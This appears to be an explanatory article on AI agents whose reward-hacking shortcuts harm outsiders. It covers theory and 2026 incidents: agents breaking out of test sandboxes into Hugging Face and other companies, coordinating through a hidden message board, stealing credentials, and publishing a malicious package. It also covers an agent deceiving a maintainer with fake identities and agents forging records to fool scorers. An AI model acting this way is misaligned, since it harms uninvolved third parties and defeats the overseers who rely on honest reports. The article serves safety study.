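# When an AI agent's shortcut to its objective harms people outside its training or test environment

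## Agents, scores and the people outside the test

On 30 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an AI assistant removed a gym member from the waiting list for a class. Its user, an Australian man, had asked whether it could move him up the list. He had not asked it to remove anyone, and when he told it to put the other member back, it could not. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, treated the case as specification gaming, in which an AI system technically achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

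AI researchers have long studied specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Many examples are funny, but not those in which the agent's shortcut harms someone who has no part in the task.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps to complete a task. It might open a web page, run a program and use the result to choose its next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems because they act autonomously, plan far ahead and work towards underspecified objectives. An underspecified objective names a result but leaves open how to reach it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) draws on dozens of breaches in which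 humans had set the objective and the agents had improvised the means.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the *reward*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives positive numbers for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot's behaviour shifts towards whatever scores highest. For a coding agent, the reward might be the share of tests that its program passes. Once people use an agent in daily life, there is usually no score, and the user's request becomes the objective, as it did for the gym assistant.

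The *environment* is the set of files, tools, networks and scoring rules within which developers train or test an agent. A task's *scope* is the systems and actions it permits. A *sandbox* is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. These boundaries can differ. If somebody leaves a network connection open, the agent may be able to reach a stranger's server that no task permits it to touch. OpenAI's agents crossed all three boundaries in July 2026, when they left their sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

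*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots, which keeps uptime high but leaves the system open to attack.

A *third party*, or outsider, is a person or organisation affected by the agent that neither set the task nor agreed to take part in it. Economists call the costs such people bear *externalities*. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition, but that an externality is usually defined as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect or that the people who cause it do not fully bear. For an agent, the relevant feature is that the decision-maker never takes the cost into account, and *externality* has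 that sense here.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that places orders for a company. Each order changes the supplier's books, a rival's revenue and, if the goods matter for safety, the risk to workers. None of these parties had a say in giving the agent the job. The book treats expected harm as the product of four factors: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation, which is how far an error spreads before anyone notices. The externality is the sum of this product over every party the action reaches. Propagation distinguishes an agent from a clerk, since an agent may place forty mistaken orders before anyone looks.

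Not all of these effects justify a complaint. A company has good reason to complain if an agent breaks into its servers, but little reason if it loses an order in fair competition. The person who gives an agent permission to act is often not the one who needs a remedy, and the injured party often has no way to contact the person in charge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear third-party effects in 30 of the items it examined, and those affected rarely received notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

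### Why leaving outsiders out of the score leaves them unprotected

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems concerning accidents, which it defines as cases where a system designed for a particular task produces harmful and unexpected results. It treats side effects and reward hacking as separate problems, both caused by specifying the wrong objective. A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to the world that its objective does not mention. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will move the box but knock over a vase in its path. In *reward hacking*, the agent earns its reward without doing the intended task, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. A shortcut that harms people outside the test usually combines the two, because the shortcut is a reward hack and the harm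 is a side effect.

An agent that maximises its score compares courses of action by score alone, and the score leaves out losses to outsiders. Suppose the careful route scores 1.00 and the careless one 1.01. The agent takes the careless one whether it breaks a vase or destroys a hospital's patient records. Amodei and colleagues likewise argued that even a tiny advantage on the task can be enough to make an agent cause major disruption elsewhere. Designers can subtract points for breaking vases if they think of vases in advance, but they cannot list everything an agent ought to leave alone. Some researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general, with formulas called impact measures.

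Scoring only results makes the problem worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which evaluate outcomes, from objectives that evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate humans. Under a consequentialist objective, two routes to the same outcome earn the same reward. If the recorded outcome is "correct answer submitted", an agent that works out the answer gets the same reward as one that takes it from somebody else's computer. A designer could also record what happened to other people's computers, but somebody would have to observe it.

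*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's score includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value there. This is because, if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on something the score includes, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

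How much of this carries over to outsiders depends on whether their interests compete with the score. An agent writing a poem has nothing to gain from taking a stranger's place on a waiting list. Leaving outsiders out of the score removes one reason to spare them, but it creates a reason to hurt them only when hurting them would raise the score. The model also understates the risk to outsiders, because its missing attributes are all things that the agent's principal, the person it works for, values. The principal may not care about a stranger's interests, and then even a score that perfectly captured the principal's wishes would not protect the stranger. The gym user happened to mind, but another user might not have. Amodei and colleagues recognized this too. They described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, because a side effect that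 everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

A modern agent's behaviour also depends on more than its score. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of consideration for other people, and developers train them to refuse some requests. Peter Steinberger, who created the software that the gym user ran, told Information Age (*AI agent hacks gym to book workout*) that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually reject this kind of behaviour. He may well be right. That would be consistent with the arithmetic, which implies only that the restraint has to come from something other than the score.

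### Harm as a by-product and harm as a means

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overloads another company's service with requests. The agent gains nothing from the overload, so the harm is a *by-product* of pursuing its goal. In the gym example, the agent needed the other member's place on the list. Harm is a *means* when, as here, the shortcut is to use an outsider's data, credentials, place or labour.

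*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for telling the two apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. So he intends the payout but not the loss of the car, even though he foresaw it. If the gym member had been about to drop out anyway, the assistant could have done nothing and its user would still have moved up, so the removal was a means. If the overloaded service had been about to fail anyway, doing nothing would still have left the monitoring agent without its prices, so the overload was a side effect.

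The test depends on what the agent believes. An agent that mistakes a real company's server for part of a security exercise is using the server as a means, but it doesn't believe it is using an outsider. The test also has a gap when it comes to data. When an agent copies a stranger's password, the password is useful to the agent but the stranger's loss of security is not, so under a strict reading of the test the loss is unintended.

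The philosopher Warren Quinn's account of harmful *direct* agency covers cases where the harm itself is not useful to the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it, such agency means deliberately involving the victims in something in order to further one's purpose through their involvement. Taking the password then counts as using its owner, which is surely right. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Quinn thought such conduct harder to justify because it presumes that the victim is available for one's purposes. Whether a language model presumes anything is open to dispute, but either way it pursues its objective by involving the victim.

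Philosophers who defend the distinction still hold that a harmful by-product is justified only if the good achieved is in proportion to the harm and the person acting has looked for less harmful alternatives. The two fields also use "side effect" differently. Philosophers use it for something the agent did not intend, while AI researchers use it for any change not specified in the objective. A stolen password can therefore be a side effect in the AI sense even though a philosopher would call it a means. The term "by-product" avoids this confusion.

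The distinction matters in practice because it affects how much reward the agent gives up by sparing the outsider. When the harm is a by-product, the agent can often avoid it while losing little reward. The robot can walk round the vase, and the monitoring agent can send its requests more slowly. In the numbers used earlier, any penalty above 0.01 changes the choice. When the outsider is the means, the agent has to give up the shortcut to spare the outsider. If the agent cannot solve the task by any permitted route, the careful option scores 0 and the shortcut scores 1, so a penalty has to outweigh the entire reward for the task.

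### What an agent can damage

*AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, sorts real-world harm by the kind of loss, such as loss of privacy, money, health or reputation. For shortcuts it is more useful to sort by what the agent lays hands on:

- Systems: servers, accounts and software belonging to others, which an agent may break into, alter or overload.
- Confidential data: passwords, personal records or unpublished answers, which an agent can copy while the owner notices nothing missing.
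- People whom the agent deceives or displaces, such as the gym member, or the customers in another example from Chocron and colleagues, whom an agent harasses with guilt-laden messages because such messages reduce cancellations.
- Shared public services, such as a clinic's booking system or a government website, where the cost may spread over many users who never learn its cause.

A single shortcut can fall under several of these headings, as when an agent breaks into a server to copy the data on it.

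### Neighbouring problems

Agents can also cause harm through deliberate misuse or hijacking, rather than reward hacking. In deliberate misuse, a human wants the harm and the agent carries it out. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty targets. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Chocron and colleagues put hijacking in the same class as reward hacking because in both the operator who deployed the agent meant no harm. That grouping suits their purpose of tracing an agent to its operator. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance treats malicious exploitation separately, which is more useful for explaining why the harm happened, because a hijacked agent serves a harmful purpose that somebody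 supplied, while the purpose a reward-hacking agent serves may be entirely innocent.

Some reward hacking hurts nobody outside the test. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, including a game-playing system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Marklund and colleagues call most examples in the earlier literature benign. The mechanism is the same as in the harmful cases, and much of the difference depends on what the agent can reach. In Marklund and colleagues' model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent cannot exploit a flaw in a booking system to remove someone from a waiting list unless it is able to find the flaw.

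The distinction between reward hacking and misuse is the hardest of these to maintain. A user who asks an agent to move him up a queue is asking for something that may come at someone else's expense, and he may prefer not to know how the agent does it. The gym user did not explicitly approve the removal, so his case is closer to reward hacking. If he had learned of the method and told the assistant to continue, the next removal would have been misuse on his part.

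## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. They broke in to get what they thought Hugging Face held, so their actions were not a byproduct in the sense used above, although OpenAI's technical report on the incident called them a byproduct of attempts to solve the test.

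### What the agents were supposed to do

The test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws, all since repaired, in ordinary programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then use the flaw to run code that the program's security should prevent. As proof, it submits a secret string, the flag, that it has no legitimate way to obtain. Security exercises for humans often use the same format, known as capture-the-flag.

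To pass, an agent must capture the flag by using the flaw it was given. In Wang and colleagues' design, a second AI model reads the record of the run to check this. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, 90 of them through other flaws. Those 90 were also shortcuts, but they harmed no one outside the test because every program involved was inside it. Wang and colleagues also blocked most internet access, partly so that agents could not search for answers, and warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit.

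OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own computers. The test's maintainers had no part in that run, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted by the security writer Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two models took part in the intrusion. One was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

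OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI uses in its products: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they happen. But they had no direct internet access, and METR found that the task text made it clear that they should use only the specified flaw and would fail if they got the flag another way.

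### From 8 to 13 July

OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The sandbox failed because agents found more previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. The first successful connection was to a public bug-tracking page, just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

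OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the package service. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on what METR calls the message board.

On 9 July, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it from then on as a base for reaching other systems. That evening they found a leaked credential for an account at a software storage platform, which OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1", and began storing tools and data in the account.

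An agent noticed that Hugging Face hosted a dataset of another AI model's recorded attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many of its tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. On the morning of 10 July, another agent found 14 working sets of ordinary users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Agents spent much of that day requesting access to private datasets, and a few obtained it.

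The agents broke in at about 04:40 on 11 July, when one of them extracted confidential data, including credentials, from one of the production servers that run Hugging Face's live service. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. Shortly after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and before midnight one had full control of a machine there. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in less than 13 hours.

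At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including some of the most important coordinators. The rest carried on and downloaded private test data that day, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Shortly after midnight, they copied four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July, an agent also altered a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge its change, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face shut the agents out later that day.

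METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when it began, though some perhaps took part only briefly. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions in the attack.

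### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and a combination of warnings pointed to a break-in. Staff then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off safeguards of this kind for the attackers. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, which they could run on their own machines.

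Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside the company. Agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had recovered and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this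 exchange, which connected the two incidents.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that same day, described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. So for a week after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face did not know whose they were, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had been there.

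### The outsiders and what happened to them

The intrusion affected these outsiders:

- **Hugging Face.** Agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, its internal network and its staff messaging system. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.
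- **Owners of private datasets on Hugging Face.** The agents got into five datasets whose names and contents suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym problems and solutions. They also copied some private material into public areas of the site. In one case an agent encrypted a private CyberGym archive and uploaded it in five pieces.
- **The Modal customer.** Agents seized control of this customer's application and sent their traffic through it for days. Modal's chief technology officer, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code.
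- **The account holder at Organization 1.** From 9 to 13 July the agents used this person's or company's account as a warehouse for stolen credentials, data and attack tools.
- **Users whose credentials were already exposed online.** Agents used these people's accounts to act on Hugging Face under their names. One agent chose a particular stolen credential for an access request because the account looked well established, and so more likely to win approval. That deceived whoever handled the request as well as misusing the account.

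Several of these people had been careless with a password or a setting, and the agents exploited this. Their carelessness may affect their share of the blame, but it doesn't make them participants in OpenAI's test.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. Modal's own platform was not breached. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the one account, and reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

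### The dispute over motive

OpenAI says that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Hugging Face similarly inferred from the agents' actions and the datasets they opened that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problems. OpenAI had more evidence, since it reviewed the agents' runs, including their chains of thought, which are the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. It also looked back through the models' training and found earlier cases of agents copying answers, and stealing the solutions fits that history well.

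METR disagrees about the main motive. Its investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and concluded that the agents chiefly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. To test this, they took 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment and had an AI model label one or more reasons each agent gave. Of the 100, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 wanted solutions or recordings of other agents' attempts. When the model had to pick one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or recordings for about 30%.

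Those percentages are uncertain. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. The categories also overlap, as METR acknowledges, because an agent might want a recording of someone else's attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. For the same reason, the list of stolen files cannot settle the question.

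What the agents already knew is better evidence. Within hours of the message board's opening, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the right flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a judge to review their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no genuine solution to steal. An agent in that position has little use for a stolen solution. It needs to know what the judge checks, so that it can make a calculated flag look like the result of solving the task. METR's account is therefore more likely, at least for the agents that started and directed the attack, though many of those that followed would no doubt have welcomed a solution as well.

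Hundreds of agents broke into another company to find a way around the judge. METR believes OpenAI had left that check out of its version of the test, so any agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

The dispute affects what kind of shortcut this was. If the agents wanted solutions to submit, the break-in was itself the shortcut. If METR is right, they broke in to research a shortcut they meant to take later, against OpenAI's scorer. The break-in would still be part of an attempt at reward hacking, because they wanted a pass they had not earned, but the harm to Hugging Face would be less directly connected to the reward.

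That extra step widens the range of possible victims. Only a few places hold the answers to a given test, and their owners can guard them, but clues about a scorer might turn up anywhere. One coordinating agent sent others through Hugging Face's network to look for systems connected with its own test, though it noted that there was probably no connection. Better protection for the answer files would not have stopped that search.

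The step also lowers the penalty needed to protect an outsider. In the earlier example, the penalty had to outweigh the entire reward, but a clue that might not help is worth much less than a certain pass. If breaking in gave one chance in twenty of passing, any penalty above 0.05 would deter an agent that weighed its options by expected score. Some of these agents seem not to have done so. METR found that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and 21 of the 100 gave helping other agents as one of their reasons.

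The two accounts also suggest different conclusions about whether the attack worked. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, which is reasonable if the objective was to get the files. METR found that by 13 July the agents still had no general method of fooling the scorer.

### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody has a complete record of what the agents did. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs it recovered from the Modal customer's application, and it could decipher most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted material. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and METR saw only part of that traffic.

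In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, an agent had also falsified the record of an action to show a false result or a command that had never run. Every case METR found was a small trial whose stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, though METR might have missed more skilful forgeries.

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, but found that it had poor judgement and that its summaries tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their remit ended on 13 July, so the account of what agents did inside OpenAI's own systems the following week comes from OpenAI.

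METR could not explain why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. It suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. If so, the attack lost its leading agents by accident, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the attack. METR also did not look closely at what the agents submitted when their time ran out, so it is unclear whether any of them passed by breaking into Hugging Face.

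## Other cases in tests, training and everyday use

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It found that its AI model, Claude, had broken into three real organisations. Over the next two months, OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered third parties' systems in hacking tests by the same outside company, Irregular.

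### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Its tests for Anthropic were capture-the-flag tasks against fictional companies. Irregular meant to seal the test environment off from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic also ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in its public products. An agent that couldn't reach its fictional target could therefore end up on the real internet.

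In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The agent took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's live service. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company had the right name and the exercise network could reach it.

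It's a stretch to call this a shortcut. The agent attacked a company that happened to share a name with its target, but the flag was in Irregular's environment, so a successful attack presumably wouldn't have helped it win the game. The agent misjudged the scope of its task, but the company's loss was the same as if the agent had attacked it to cheat.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is closer to a shortcut. Among the fictional company's files, the agent found setup instructions that told new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. To register on PyPI, the agent needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to raise money for a phone number,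 at one point by trying to use credentials for online payment services. When this failed, it found a free email provider that did not require one.

The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside machines downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

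Claude did not know that this security company existed when it published the package. It chose a public place for its attack, so the victims were a matter of chance. The attack was meant for a fictional target, and the harm to the owners of the other 14 machines was a by-product. The harm to the security company was also a by-product at first, but the company became a means to Claude's objective once Claude used its credentials. Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet was "surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

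Anthropic's other two incidents are less well documented. In one, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real. In the other, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search missed this incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude turned out to have internet access. Anthropic has not studied this case as closely as the other three, but does not think it was more severe.

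In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, arguing that Claude had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that account in September. After rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly.

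OpenAI (2026) reports a case at Irregular that closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7. A fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and OpenAI's model broke into the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. By early August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still going on.

In May 2026, Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during a cybersecurity test. Google has published no technical report on the incidents, so this account relies on its statements to reporters, compiled in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026). One organisation shared its name with a fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password there. In the other two cases, it used credentials exposed in public code repositories. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering,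 said that Gemini believed the sites were in scope. Google also said that the model stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google did not disclose the incidents at first, reportedly because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. The companies may agree, but their own assessments are not public.

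Even less is known about Meta's case, and the extent of the damage is unclear. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw at another company. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reports Irregular's reply that the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed and that there was no sandbox escape. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective.

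Counting each company's cases separately gives nine incidents at four developers. All nine happened in one contractor's tests, so they are not independent failures of containment. There may also be fewer than nine sets of victims. Three developers describe an attack on a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and none of them identifies the company, so it could be the same one. The incidents are stronger evidence about agents than about containment, because models from four different developers found an open connection and used it to break into somebody's systems.

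### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to see what the models could do under the conditions of a real attacker, who can go online and download tools. It also had the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation, with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag.

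According to OpenAI's account, the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but gave no instructions about what the agents could and could not do on the open internet. AISI had not thought safety-trained models needed such instructions.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that AISI had not permitted. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most of those came from a single agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to get them or their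 AI coding tools to run the contents.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no real-world harm from them, although some actions had what it calls a limited effect.

That finding is fair if harm means damage to computers or stolen data. But the maintainer spent time arguing with people who did not exist, and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, had to help clean up and warn its users. These burdens were small and fell on people who had no part in the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the sequence its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

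The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent found an access token that an agent from another developer had left in public, and used it to look for a way into the simulated range. It also registered accounts with outside internet providers. Separately, it opened a server in its own environment to the internet. The server held attack code meant for software on the range. This setup did not work, and nobody outside appears to have connected to the server.

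These agents knew they had internet access, so Anthropic's explanation from July, that the models had been told something false about their connection, does not apply. They may still have been confused about what was real, and AISI says its evidence on this is mixed. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and they did not need to, because the permitted connection already let them reach the maintainer.

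Pressing him to accept the code was a shortcut because AISI had built a route to the flag through its simulated networks, and the agent instead tried to reach it by gaining a stranger's trust. By Ward and colleagues' test, the deception was a means to that end, since the agent would have had no reason to invent people if it could have got the code accepted without them.

### ROME and the diverted processors

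ROME is an agent model built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (December 2025), describes how a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to probe the internal network and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder, but then found that the times of the alerts matched training episodes in which the agent was running tools and code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either.

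An AI was widely reported to have taught itself to mine cryptocurrency, but the case is a poor example of harm to outsiders. The processors had been provided for the training run, so the people who lost computing power and paid the extra cost were those who had set the task. The report identifies no outside victim. Somebody owned the machine at the other end of the agent's connection, but the report does not suggest that the agent broke into it.

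The report also does not show that mining was a shortcut. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of the agent's tool use, but does not show that mining earned any reward or how the money would have helped with a task. The agent may have been gathering resources it expected to be useful, or repeating something from its training data. An outside reader can't tell without the transcripts of those episodes. The case does establish that an agent in training can reach beyond the permitted environment without being asked to, which would be a danger to outsiders on a less closely monitored network.

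### The Medicare portal and other research tasks

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system on 18 June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, it was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials are not aware of it accessing any personal information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four government systems.

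The episode reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) probably did not happen in everyday use, though the headline could suggest that a customer's assistant was responsible. OpenAI says it found the episode in August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. The agent was researching public spending and had to go online, so its internet access was presumably intended, but its entry into the closed part of the portal was unintended.

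The published accounts don't give enough information to tell whether this was reward hacking. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their test or clues about the scorer. The Medicare agent seems to have been looking for the statistics it had been asked to find, and the accounts mention no attempt to copy an answer or fool a scorer. If its answer earned a score, breaking in was a shortcut, an unintended route to that score. Otherwise, it is better described as an agent that treated a refusal as an obstacle. The distinction makes no practical difference to Services Australia, the agency whose server it entered.

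Other OpenAI agents left traces on outside websites while working on similar questions. Fortune (2026) reports that agents edited a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher nearly 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Others requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, writing their queries about crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

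The teacher's wiki was used as a place to post messages, much as OpenAI's own package service had been before the Hugging Face intrusion. The teacher had not agreed to this, although the wiki was not hacked in any dramatic sense and the 30 edits could be removed in an afternoon. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared.

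### The gym booking

The assistant that removed an Australian gym member from a waiting list was in everyday use, and the removal was its second shortcut. According to Axios, the assistant had earlier found a flaw in the booking system that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It later discovered that the system also let customers cancel each other's reservations.

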